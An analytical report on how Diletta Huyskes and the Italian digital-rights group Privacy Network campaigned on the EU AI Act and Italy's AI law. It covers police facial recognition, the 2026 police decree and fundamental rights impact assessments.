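# Diletta Huyskes and Privacy Network on the EU AI Act and Its Implementation in Italy

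## Huyskes, Privacy Network and the two laws they sought to change

Diletta Huyskes is an Italian researcher who studies the ethics and social effects of technology. For several years she also led advocacy at Privacy Network, an Italian non-profit that campaigns for privacy and other digital rights. She was in that role while the European Union negotiated the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, which came into force on 1 August 2024. Privacy Network and its allies then concentrated on the Italian government's own AI bill, which Parliament passed as Law 132/2025. The campaigners wanted both laws to set tighter limits on police use of facial recognition, require organisations to assess the effect on people's rights before using a risky system, and make supervisors independent of the government.

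In her own name, Huyskes has spoken and written mostly about automated decisions in general, asking who designs them, whom they harm and who should answer for the harm. The detailed demands on the AI Act and the Italian law come from papers that Privacy Network, or a coalition it belongs to, issued. She ran Privacy Network's advocacy team for much of the period, so she probably shaped some of them.

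### Huyskes's career

Huyskes trained as a philosopher. Her CV, published by the Milan graduate school NASP, lists a first degree from Milan in 2018 and a master's from Leiden in August 2020. In her Leiden thesis, "AI, Ain't I a Woman?", she examined gender bias in AI and sought a feminist ethics of technology "between Automated Decision Making and the European Legislation". She finished it eight months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

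According to her CV, she became head of advocacy at Privacy Network in February 2020, coordinating a team that ran research projects and campaigns. A biography from CPDP, a yearly data protection conference in Brussels, gives 2019 as the start, but 2020 is the safer date because the CV is older and includes the month. In 2021 she worked at Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, first on how Italian bodies collected and reused data during the pandemic and then on data ethics. She also began a doctorate in sociology at Milan, with fieldwork in Italy and the Netherlands on how public bodies come to automate decisions. According to her profile in *Researchers & Society and Values (SV)*, a staff page of Milan's Centre for Philosophy and Technology (PHILTECH), the behaviour, choices and negotiations of particular people shape these systems, and discrimination can grow out of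 them.

In 2023 Huyskes co-founded Immanence, a company that assesses the social risks of digital technologies for businesses and public administrations. Her co-founder Luna Bianchi said in Innovation Origins' *Immanence makes your company's AI systems ethical, case by case* that they first discussed the idea in February 2022, just after Huyskes had given a speech at the lower house of the Italian parliament. Bianchi also said that an EU law was coming and the firm was trying to anticipate it. Huyskes therefore had a commercial stake in the law while she was still campaigning on it, since requiring organisations to assess their AI systems makes work for a firm that sells assessments. She was open about this. The programme for her June 2023 talk, We Make Future's *Digital Responsibility* (2023), lists both jobs, and according to her CV, she was teaching AI impact assessment from 2020, well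 before the company existed. The overlap still matters for anyone weighing Privacy Network's demand for wider assessment duties.

It is unclear whether or when she left the advocacy post. Her CPDP biography, from the first half of 2024, still lists her as Head of Advocacy & Policy. Her more recent PHILTECH profile describes her as a postdoctoral researcher on a project called "Towards a Decolonized Artificial Intelligence", affiliated with Utrecht University's Data School, and doesn't mention Privacy Network. This is consistent with her leaving after spring 2024 but doesn't establish that she did. Because she may have left, the organisation's 2025 and 2026 papers are weaker evidence of her own views than its earlier ones.

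### Her case for regulation

Huyskes explained her general view in full to Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsible innovation, after she published a book on technology and social struggles in 2024. She starts with the bicycle, whose first designers did not have women in mind. She argues that designers' choices determine whom an object serves, and that people stop noticing those choices once they take the object for granted. AI designers make such choices about the training data, the type of model, the indicators and the weights. If the data represent some groups badly, the results will be partial and may discriminate.

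Huyskes argues that the history of innovation has taught people to think that no human has to answer for the result once they hand a task to a machine. She rejects this idea, and told Fondazione Bassetti that "those who hold control of these tools" must answer for the result, rather than the ordinary people who use them. She adds that engineers test whether a system works by technical and statistical measures, which leave out what she calls social efficiency, meaning whether the system works well for the people it affects. She doubts that turning engineers into ethicists would solve this, because people with different training pursue different objectives. She would rather put several professions on the same team.

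She concludes from this that action has to come before the harm. In the Netherlands, officials used sensitive data to wrongly flag families as likely fraudsters, and the families lost their child benefits. People protested there, but Italy had seen no comparable scandal, and she asked Fondazione Bassetti's interviewer, "do we really need a scandal to realize what is happening?" She wants organised groups of citizens to take part in decisions about such systems before governments adopt them. Huyskes (2024), in *Tecnologia della rivoluzione*, the book on which the interview was based, illustrates the danger with a character named Sara, an unemployed single mother and immigrant. A government's model gives Sara a high risk score because she resembles people in past records, and the score makes her a suspect regardless of what she has done.

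The Dutch case only partly supports this argument. According to the foundation, the authorities had kept some of the data illegally, so a rule against part of what they did already existed, and nobody enforced it in time. That is at least as much a reason to want strong supervisors as to want new duties. Huyskes's doctoral research raises another difficulty for prevention. If discrimination comes from the daily choices of the people who run a system, an assessment before launch will miss some of it, and somebody has to check again once the system is in use. Bianchi drew the same conclusion for their company, telling Innovation Origins that fixed formulas fail and that systems need constant monitoring. The abstract of Huyskes's 2023 talk for We Make Future makes both complaints, that governments delegate decisions about public services to software without evaluating the risks and without monitoring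 how it performs.

None of this is a position on particular articles of the AI Act. Huyskes did discuss the law in an interview with Ilaria Lorusso and Luca Mattei for ITSS Verona, a group that studies international security. The group's notice of the interview introduces her as Privacy Network's head of advocacy and lists the topic as the challenge AI poses to human rights and how the "upcoming AI Act" deals with it. The interview is evidence that she spoke for the organisation on the law before it took effect, but the notice attributes no specific demand to her.

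### Privacy Network and its coalitions

In 2022 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, asked for comments on draft guidelines about facial recognition in policing. In its response, Privacy Network described its mission as a new culture of defending privacy and inviolable rights, and said technology should serve people and not give anyone a tool to repress or discriminate. It began with advocacy and later added research and legal action, by which it means intervening where someone has broken the law.

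The response also shows how the organisation lobbies. Privacy Network first calls for a ban on facial recognition, at least until the technology is trustworthy enough, then goes through the Board's draft almost paragraph by paragraph, commenting and proposing changes. Where the Board had listed police uses of the technology, for instance, Privacy Network suggested the words "include but are not limited to", so that the list would not go out of date. In these papers, Privacy Network requests better safeguards on a practice as a fallback in case the lawmaker refuses to prohibit it, without accepting the practice itself. This gives officials changes they can adopt without agreeing to a ban. It also makes success hard to judge, because Privacy Network can win an amendment but fail to get the ban in the same vote.

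At European level, Privacy Network joined Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric mass surveillance led by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. In 2021 the campaign launched a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the Commission must respond to if a million people sign. It gathered 78,092 signatures, according to the news agency Pressenza. The campaign could not claim mass public support, but its demand for a ban got much further among legislators than one would expect from so few signatures.

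In Italy, Privacy Network has worked mainly in alliance with other groups. In March 2024 it published a proposal for an independent national AI authority with The Good Lobby, which campaigns for more open and accountable policymaking, and the Hermes Center, which works on transparency and digital rights. In a policy paper for Hermes and The Good Lobby that May, Di Salvo (2024) credits the proposal as the basis of the section on the national authority. The three groups reissued the proposal in January 2025, with a long addendum, as *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell’Autorità Nazionale per l’Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025).

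By then they were part of a larger coalition, the Digital Human Rights Network (Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali), which they had formed in October 2024 with Strali, Period Think Tank and Amnesty International Italia. According to the addendum, the campaign from then on should be treated as the shared work of all six. The coalition's founding statement, Rete Diritti Umani Digitali's *Manifesto* (2025), calls for AI governance that is independent of politics and open to civil society. It also calls for transparency in administrative decisions, above all automated ones, because Italian authorities must give reasons for their decisions. By July 2026, when the coalition sent Parliament Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali's *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni nell’ambito del parere sull’A.G. n. 418* (2026), it had grown to ten members with the addition of Sloweb, Italiani Senza Cittadinanza, Antigone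 and Comunicazione pubblica. A position signed by ten organisations carries more weight with a committee than one from a small association, but it is harder to trace to Privacy Network, let alone to Huyskes.

### The AI Act

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Slides by Progetto Winston Smith (2023), an Italian privacy project, show that the proposal separated prohibited systems from "high-risk" ones. The final law kept this division. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024, and the Council approved it in May.

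The Act scales its duties to the risk that a use of AI carries:

- **Prohibited uses.** These include some forms of social scoring and building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. Live facial recognition by police in public places is also here, though with exceptions.
- **High-risk uses.** One group consists of AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery and toys. The other is a list of sensitive areas, among them hiring, education, welfare benefits, policing, migration and the courts. The provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, must manage risks, check the quality of data, keep documentation and design for human oversight. The deployer, who uses the system, has separate duties, and some deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.
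- **Uses that call for disclosure.** People should know, for example, that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
- **Everything else.** The Act adds very little here.

General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have their own set of rules.

Much of this fits Huyskes's general case. The main duties fall on the organisations that build and use the systems, many of them apply before any harm occurs, and software that a welfare office uses to grant or withdraw benefits counts as high-risk. The Act fits her case less well in sorting systems largely by their intended purpose, because her research traces many of the problems to what a particular office does with a system after buying it. The deployer's duties come closest to addressing this.

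Much also depends on national governments. Each state decides whether its police may use live facial recognition within the Act's limits, and sets many of the penalties. Article 70 requires each state to name at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks the systems themselves. In their addendum, Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Hermes Center recall that parts of European civil society had criticised the final compromise for leaving too much to member states. They conclude that protecting rights would now depend heavily on each government's political will, and that the campaign had to move to the national level.

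The Act applies in stages. The prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and the rules on general-purpose models and national authorities in August 2025. Casonato (2025), in *AI Act*, pointed out that all the high-risk rules were to wait until the summer of 2026 or 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the "digital omnibus" on AI, which would among other things postpone the high-risk duties, including impact assessments. The change had to become law before 2 August 2026, when most of those duties were due to start. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a briefing for privacy professionals, reported that negotiators failed to reach a deal on 28 April 2026. They had settled many points, but not whether to move AI in products such as machinery and toys under the rules for each sector, as Parliament wanted. At the end of that month, the original date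 still stood and a delay was still under negotiation.

### The Italian law

The Italian government presented its bill, Senate bill 1146, in May 2024, before the AI Act came into force. The Senate passed it on 20 March 2025 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where it became bill 2316. The Chamber amended it in June, and the Senate gave final approval in September. It became Law 132 of 23 September 2025 and took effect on 10 October. The lawyers Bonsignore and Checcacci (2025), in *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA*, call it the first comprehensive national AI law in the EU.

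Officially, the Italian law only complements the AI Act. It requires courts and officials to interpret it in line with the Act and provides that it creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. Bonsignore and Checcacci show that the second provision is hard to reconcile with the rest of the law, which regulates health care, public administration, justice and work regardless of risk level. In health care, for instance, patients must be told that AI is being used, what benefit to expect from it and the logic behind the decision, which is more than the AI Act requires. The rules for public administration are close to Huyskes's view of responsibility. AI may support a decision, but the competent official remains answerable for it, and the people concerned must be able to find out how the system works and trace its use.

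The campaigners were less pleased with how the law handled their main concerns. It named two governmental agencies, AgID and ACN, as the national AI authorities, and it left police use of AI to decrees that the government had twelve months to write. The coalition wrote its July 2026 submission in response to the draft of one such decree. The Council of Ministers approved the decree in August, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* later reported that the text had not yet been published in the Official Gazette.

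## Which uses of AI should be banned, and the police exceptions

The police decree has since become law. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), it appeared in the Official Gazette on 15 September as Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, and its rules apply from 30 September. It gives Italian police a legal basis for live facial recognition in public places, a practice Privacy Network had wanted lawmakers to ban.

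### What police can do with a face

A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it uses one-to-one matching. It compares one face with one stored image to check whether the person is who they claim to be. Identification is a one-to-many search that compares an unknown face with everyone in a database. Most of the dispute concerns identification at a distance, where people walking past a camera have not said who they are and may not know that a search is happening.

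According to Privacy Network, the software finds a face, works out the position of the head, rotates and scales the image, turns the facial measurements into a code, and compares that code with stored ones. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) explains that the system calculates how alike two faces are and returns a list of candidates with percentages, so it doesn't strictly recognise anybody. The operator has to decide how close a resemblance counts as a match, and a looser setting finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones.

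Police can run the search live, while the person is on camera, or retrospectively, on recorded footage. A live match lets an officer stop someone on the spot. A retrospective search can reconstruct where a person went over days or weeks, and police can run it a few hours after a demonstration on footage of everyone who attended. The AI Act regulates live use much more strictly. The Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali, the coalition to which Privacy Network belongs, thinks this is a mistake and cites a joint opinion in which the EU's data protection bodies had already criticised the distinction.

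### Privacy Network's argument in 2022

Privacy Network begins its reply to the European Data Protection Board by claiming that many studies have found the technology inaccurate and prone to bias, and that poor lighting or a badly placed camera can make the results worse. The support for this technical claim is thin, because the reference for those studies is a campaign paper by EDRi, the European network behind Reclaim Your Face. Privacy Network then quotes a warning that even an error rate of 0.016% would wrongly flag hundreds of people. It attributes the warning to the Board, but its footnote cites a 2019 paper by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights.

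Suppose that cameras in a large railway station scan 100,000 people a day. At an error rate of 0.016%, the system would wrongly flag 16 of them daily, or 240 over 15 days. If it also correctly flagged one wanted person each day, 16 of every 17 alerts would still be false, which is a good reason for officers to treat an alert as a prompt to check someone's documents and never as grounds for arrest. But "hundreds" of errors in a day would require more than a million scans. The 240 flags might also involve far fewer than 240 people, since a commuter who resembles someone on the list could be flagged every morning. The real rate depends on the cameras, the database and the chosen threshold, and it can be much higher than average for some ethnic groups.

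Privacy Network's second premise is that a government could later use the camera data against minorities or political opponents. Records of who passed which camera show where people live, whom they meet and sometimes what they believe, and Privacy Network notes that the rule of law was already in crisis in some EU countries. This leads to the third premise, the "chilling effect", which is that people who expect the police to identify them may stay away from a protest. Privacy Network offers no measurement of this effect. Unlike with the argument from error, better software does not weaken this argument, because more reliable identification gives protesters more reason to stay at home.

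Finally, Privacy Network turns to EU law, which allows a government to restrict fundamental rights only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. It infers that restrictions must meet specific needs, which makes mass measures generally unlawful, and that police may not use an intrusive method where a milder one would work as well. It concludes that recognising individuals in public spaces "will never be proportionate", because the authorities could use it for mass surveillance and weaken the right to demonstrate.

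This seems to conflict with the opening of the same paper, where Privacy Network asks for a ban "at least until" facial recognition is trustworthy enough. If identification in public can never be proportionate, no improvement in the technology could make it acceptable. The two statements are compatible if the temporary ban covers facial recognition in general, including one-to-one matching, while the permanent objection covers only identification in public. Privacy Network doesn't make that distinction, and elsewhere it says only that proportionality is "very difficult" to achieve. The permanent objection is the more important of the two because three of its four premises would hold even if the algorithm were perfect, whereas a campaign that leads with error rates risks losing the argument when those rates fall.

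The risk that authorities will misuse a power may not justify "never", because they could also misuse phone taps and house searches, and the usual remedy for those is a warrant. Privacy Network gives a better reason only in passing. Live identification in a public place is indiscriminate by definition, because the system has to process every face to find one. A phone tap also catches innocent people, but only those who talk to the target.

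Privacy Network also proposed rules in case the ban failed. Police should use facial recognition only for a limited list of crimes, only in an existing investigation, and only after showing that ordinary methods such as normal CCTV are not enough. A judge should approve some uses in advance. Police should tell anyone they identify that they used the technology, have an outside auditor check their compliance every year, and publish the reports. Privacy Network added that a vague interest in public order or security would not pass the test of necessity, but the Italian government's draft four years later relied on almost exactly that interest.

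### The joint letters and Article 5

Between 2021 and 2023, European civil society groups sent the EU institutions a series of joint letters covering much more than facial recognition. A statement of November 2021, with more than a hundred signatories, called for bans on remote biometric identification in public, emotion recognition, predictive policing, and AI risk assessments of migrants. Another in July 2023, with about 150 signatories, repeated most of these demands as the final negotiations began. The letters show what the European coalition wanted, but the 2022 reply is better evidence of Privacy Network's own view, though it covers only part of the same list. In it, Privacy Network calls emotion recognition highly invasive, argues that faces do not always show what people feel, and asks for a general ban on police uses other than confirming or establishing identity, with possible exceptions.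 It also asks for more clarity on predictive uses and mentions borders only briefly.

The European Parliament supported much of what the campaigners wanted. In June 2023 it voted to ban live identification in public places without exceptions, and to let police search recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval. The Council insisted on exceptions and largely got them in the December agreement. The campaigners won narrow bans on emotion recognition and predictive policing, but no ban on AI risk assessments of migrants.

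| Practice | What the Act bans | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Use at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Use by police and border authorities, as high-risk |
| Predicting crime | Rating a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits | Ratings that support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime; forecasts about places |
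| Migration control | Nothing specific to migration | Risk assessments of migrants and travellers, as high-risk |
| Facial recognition databases | Building them by untargeted scraping from the internet or CCTV | Databases from other sources, such as police records |
| Searching recorded footage | Untargeted police use with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person | Targeted searches, usually with authorisation |

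Article 5 bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, if the national maximum sentence is at least four years.

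Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, though in an emergency they may start without it and apply within 24 hours.

The Act is closer to Privacy Network's fallback position than to its proposed ban. It lists crimes and requires prior authorisation. Police must also weigh the harm of not using the system, which is a weaker test than proving that ordinary methods fail. The second exception is explicitly preventive, so police can act before any investigation exists.

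Governments had a serious case for the exceptions. When someone abducts a child, the first hours matter most, and no officer can remember hundreds of photographs while watching a crowd. Police already circulate pictures of missing people and ask the public to look out for them. An absolute ban would treat a two-hour search of one station the same as permanent scanning of a city centre, which is far more intrusive.

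Even the two-hour search needs cameras, software and trained staff already in place. Once a city has paid for them, only the authorisation procedure separates the exception from general surveillance. People who trust that procedure can reasonably accept the exceptions, but anyone who doesn't has good reason to oppose the equipment. Much of the later argument in Italy was therefore about who signs the authorisation and how long it lasts.

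### Italy before the decree

Italy had already had this argument over SARI, the interior ministry's facial recognition system. One version, SARI Enterprise, searches police records for a match to a photograph, and the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, allowed it in 2018. The other, SARI Real Time, would have compared faces on live camera feeds with a watch list. The Garante rejected it in 2021 because no law authorised such processing. It warned that the system would move Italy from monitoring particular people towards possibly monitoring everyone, including people at political demonstrations who were of no interest to the police.

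At the end of 2021 the Italian Parliament adopted a moratorium on video surveillance with facial recognition in public places. It stopped mayors and private companies from installing such systems, but exempted the courts and prosecutors, as well as the police if the Garante gave a favourable opinion. Parliament first set the moratorium to end in December 2023, then extended it to 31 December 2025.

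After the moratorium ended, the police still needed a national law expressly allowing live identification before they could scan crowds, because the Act leaves that choice to each state. Italy had no duty to pass such a law, so the coalition could ask Parliament to delete the power without asking it to break EU law.

### The objections of July 2026

The government sent its draft, the *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (Camera dei deputati, 2026), to Parliament on 24 June 2026. In July, the Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali responded by restating its demand for a total ban on live and retrospective recognition. It then proposed a fallback for most of the provisions it wanted to remove, much as Privacy Network had done in 2022.

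The coalition objected most strongly to Article 10, on retrospective recognition. The draft let police collect biometric data from people entering places or events for "needs of public order and security". This could include a football match or a protest march, and nobody there had to be a suspect. The coalition wanted the article removed or, failing that, an exemption for public demonstrations. It also objected to keeping the data for seven days, since the people recorded had no connection with any crime. Italian criminal lawyers made a similar point, according to Domani's *L’Ia all’italiana*. They said police would no longer be searching for a particular suspect but identifying everyone in a crowd in advance.

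The coalition could have made a stronger legal argument on this point. It called the provision an open violation of the ban on building databases by untargeted scraping from the internet or CCTV footage. The government could answer that police who film the entrance to a stadium for a stated purpose are not scraping anything. The Garante's argument was stronger. According to *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), an analysis by the Italian consultancy noze, the Garante held in its opinion of 14 July that processing the biometric data of everyone present did not fit Article 26(10) of the Act, which permits targeted searches for people suspected or convicted of a crime.

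Article 8 of the draft covered live identification to prevent threats and to find missing people or victims. A police chief, or a provincial commander of the Carabinieri or the Guardia di Finanza, could ask a public prosecutor for authorisation. The authorisation would last up to 15 days, and the prosecutor could renew it for further 15-day periods as long as the conditions held. In urgent cases police could make the request orally. The Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali wanted a judge to decide, on a prosecutor's request, as with wiretaps in criminal investigations. It also asked for a maximum total duration and an end to oral requests.

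The comparison with wiretaps supports the coalition less than it seems to. For preventive wiretaps, which Italian police use before there is a criminal case, senior officers apply to a prosecutor under a separate procedure, and Article 8 seems to follow that model. But a preventive wiretap targets particular people, while a camera in a station scans everyone, so a procedure that is adequate for wiretaps may not be adequate for cameras. The coalition could also have cited the EU Court of Justice's 2021 ruling in *Prokuratuur*, an Estonian case about phone records. The court held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation and may later bring charges is not independent enough to authorise access to such records. The case for a cap on renewals is simpler. In the station example, each renewal adds another 240 false flags, and a measure meant to be exceptional becomes permanent after a year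 of renewals.

The coalition raised two further problems with the live system. The draft referred to identifying people "dynamically", including by location. The coalition argued that if this meant following someone from camera to camera, it was much more invasive and needed its own safeguards. The draft also let police cross-check their database with those of other public bodies, which could bring people with no criminal record into the search. The coalition criticised the draft for leaving accuracy thresholds to the interior ministry and for requiring different impact assessments for live and retrospective use.

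A new Article 359-ter of the code of criminal procedure dealt separately with live identification of suspects. Under it, a judge would authorise the search, as the coalition wanted. But the coalition asked Parliament to remove drug trafficking from the list of crimes because it considered the offence far less serious than terrorism, murder or human trafficking. Annex II of the Act includes drug trafficking, so the government could keep it on the list, but the Act also allowed Italy to leave it out. The coalition's argument would have been stronger if it had distinguished street dealing from large criminal organisations, which can be as violent as some of the groups behind the other listed crimes.

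### The government's reply and the final decree

Interior minister Matteo Piantedosi had defended the draft when the government first approved it in June. Sky TG24's *Governo, ok Cdm a decreti su IA. Piantedosi* (2026) reports that he denied it would create a "Big Brother" and described AI as a support for police work that never replaces human decisions. In August deputy justice minister Francesco Paolo Sisto told reporters that the decree entrusted nothing automatic to AI, according to Il Post. Both answers address the fear that a machine will decide whom to arrest. The coalition was at least as worried that a machine would scan everyone, which would still happen if a human checked the matches afterwards.

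Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reports that in late July a European Commission spokesperson said facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces was a prohibited practice under the AI Act. The spokesperson left out the exceptions, but the statement embarrassed the government, which had presented the decree as a way of applying the Act. The prime minister's office replied that Italy would continue to respect EU law. Vinciguerra's *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (2026) also describes a week of open quarrelling between two governing parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia, before the cabinet settled on a compromise.

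The cabinet gave the decree its final approval on 4 August. The official statement, reprinted in ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026), calls it the first comprehensive set of rules on police use of AI and says it rests on human oversight and responsibility. The details of the compromise come mostly from press reports written before the text was published.

The largest change was to Article 10. Police may now switch on facial recognition in existing CCTV systems only after a crime, and only to identify people who are already suspects, Il Post reports. Cameras at events can still record, but according to noze the police may not process the images biometrically in advance. They must delete the images after seven days unless an investigation is open. The seven-day period that the coalition attacked remains, but it now applies to ordinary footage instead of biometric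 data, which is an improvement. The revised article is also close to Privacy Network's 2022 proposal to allow facial recognition only within an investigation that had already started.

The rules on live identification changed much less. Police must now build a separate database for each operation and delete it when the authorisation expires, according to Il Post, and they may not use databases of images collected in bulk from the internet. But the prosecutor still authorises preventive use. In urgent cases, police can still begin after telling the prosecutor orally. They then have 24 hours to request authorisation, and the prosecutor has another 24 to decide. If the prosecutor refuses, police must stop and delete the data. noze reports that the 15-day limit can still be renewed.

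According to noze, a prosecutor decides on uses for prevention and a judge decides on uses in criminal investigations. Several outlets, including il Giornale in *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026), described this as a double check by prosecutor and judge, which is misleading if it suggests that both examine the same request. The June draft already divided the decisions this way, so the coalition did not get a judge for the uses where it had asked for one.

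The coalition's contribution to the changes is hard to judge. It asked for some of what the government conceded, but so did the Garante, the criminal lawyers and part of the governing majority, and the Commission's warning came days before the final vote. noze traces the change to Article 10 to the Garante's opinion. This is the most plausible explanation, because the final rule closely follows the Garante's objection.

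The Italian limit on retrospective searches matters more since the EU adopted the digital omnibus in July 2026. The EU's own limit, in Article 26, is one of the duties for high-risk systems, and the omnibus postponed the main duties for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, the decree and data protection law will probably be the main rules that stop Italian police from searching recordings of crowds at will.

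## Assessing the effect of AI on fundamental rights before it is used

The omnibus also delayed Article 27, the part of the AI Act closest to Huyskes's idea of acting before the harm. The article requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. Privacy Network and its allies wanted tougher checks. In July 2026 their coalition objected that the draft police decree didn't even apply Article 27 properly.

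### What Article 27 requires

The duty falls on deployers rather than providers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* shows that it covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A welfare office therefore has to do a FRIA, but an ordinary company that screens job applicants with AI does not, although the Act treats hiring software as high-risk. Systems that run critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt.

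The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they could suffer. It must also explain how staff will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The duty applies to the first use, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. If the deployer considers any of the information out of date, it must update it. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 doesn't require the authority to approve them, so the deployer can start using the system without waiting for a reply.

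Under the omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this duty starts on 2 December 2027. For systems already on the market or in service by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030. A ministry that starts using a system in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years without a FRIA. In *AI Omnibus*, ECNL, a European centre that works on the law affecting non-profit organisations, expects providers of non-compliant systems to rush them to market before the deadline.

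The delay does not apply to live facial recognition by police. Under Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, its use can be authorised only after a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) has been completed.

### How a FRIA differs from a data protection assessment

Many deployers already have to do a data protection impact assessment, or DPIA, when their use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. A DPIA covers the risks to people from the processing of their data, while a fundamental rights impact assessment, or FRIA, covers how the system could affect any of their fundamental rights, whether or not the harm comes from the data.

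Suppose a welfare office uses software to flag suspicious claims. The data are accurate, lawfully collected and well protected, but every flag automatically suspends the payment, and nobody answers appeals for two months. A DPIA that concentrates on data security would reveal little wrong, but a FRIA should reveal the problem, because the office has to say who could be harmed and how they can complain.

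The difference is smaller in law than in practice. EU data protection law speaks of risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which include much more than privacy. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine organisations, concedes that a good DPIA should consider all fundamental rights, but says that the vast majority of organisations give priority to data security. It offers no figures for this. It also says that some harms come from automation itself or from data that aren't personal, a point that holds however well organisations carry out their DPIAs.

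### How the demand fared in Brussels

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Gulotta (2026), in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, points out that it was added by amendment. The version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 required nearly every deployer of a high-risk system to do one. Deployers could not use the system without a detailed plan for reducing the harms they had found. Except for small and medium-sized companies, they also had to notify the national supervisor and ask bodies representing the people affected for comments, allowing six weeks for replies.

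In October 2023, during negotiations with the Council, twelve organisations wrote to Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, asking them to resist attempts to dilute the FRIA. Access Now published the letter as *European Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections*. Most of the letter was about police, migration and national security, so the organisations mentioned the FRIA only briefly.

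Parliament saved the assessment, but the final text drops much of its content. It leaves out most private deployers, no longer forbids use without a plan, and makes consultation optional. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96*, deployers "could involve" the people and groups concerned. Public authorities must put a summary of their assessment in an EU database, but police and migration authorities don't have to include one even in the database's non-public section.

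EDRi signed the October letter, but Privacy Network did not. The letter therefore shows what Privacy Network's European partners wanted and is only indirect evidence of Privacy Network's own view. Huyskes's statements on assessment, such as her 2023 complaint about governments, are more general, and she is not on record defending a particular version of Article 27.

### The checks proposed for Italy

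Privacy Network set out its position in the March 2024 proposal for a national AI authority. The European Parliament had already approved the AI Act, so the paper could influence only how Italy applied it. Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Hermes Center wanted organisations to assess their own systems before launch and again during operation. They said an assessment should cover a system's technical features and how it interacts with its surroundings. Huyskes studies how officials use these systems, and the assessment during operation fits that research better than Article 27 does.

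The three groups proposed supplementing self-assessment with outside audits and with inspections that would test a system against a legal standard. They also proposed an effective right to appeal, with a human involved in the decision, and an ombudsman to mediate disputes between citizens and public bodies.

They also called for a national register of algorithms, so that people could find out which systems public bodies use, what data go into them and what decisions come out. A right to appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know that software played a part in the decision. Italian teachers had this problem after 2016, when the education ministry used an algorithm to assign them to schools, some far from home. A union had to go to court to find out how the algorithm worked.

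Privacy Network runs an observatory of automated administration, which aims to map every automated process that Italian public bodies use directly. The three groups suggested that the new authority cooperate with it, but they cited none of its findings, not even the number of systems it had identified. They missed an opportunity, because the best evidence for a compulsory register would be a list of systems that public bodies had never disclosed. The observatory is evidence that a private association can attempt the work, but not of how much one can discover without a law that obliges public bodies to answer.

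The omnibus has since strengthened the case for a national register. The EU database also contains systems in high-risk areas that providers have decided are not high-risk. According to EDRi, providers no longer have to publish their reasons for that decision or the countries where they market the system. An Italian researcher therefore can't tell from such an entry whether the system is on sale in Italy.

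### The assessments in the police decree

In its July 2026 submission, the Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali made three criticisms of the draft's assessment rules. The draft required police to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) only for live identification, not for other high-risk systems they might use. Police had to complete the FRIA before switching the system on, but did not have to review it later. For retrospective recognition, the draft required a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) but no FRIA. The coalition considered this the most serious gap because the draft would have let police process the faces of everyone entering an event.

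The table compares the rules for two uses of facial recognition at a hypothetical march of 20,000 people. In the first, someone sets fire to a car, and the next day police look for a suspect in their recording of the march. In the second, police scan the march live, for instance because of a terrorist threat.

| Rules | Assessment | Contact with an authority |
|---|---|---|
| June draft, searching the recording | DPIA, which could cover all similar systems | Police consult the Garante before use |
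| June draft, scanning the march live | FRIA | Police notify the Garante afterwards |
| Article 27, searching the recording | FRIA, from December 2027, or by August 2030 for older systems | Police send the results to the market surveillance authority |
| The coalition's proposal, for either method | Both | Police consult the Garante before use |

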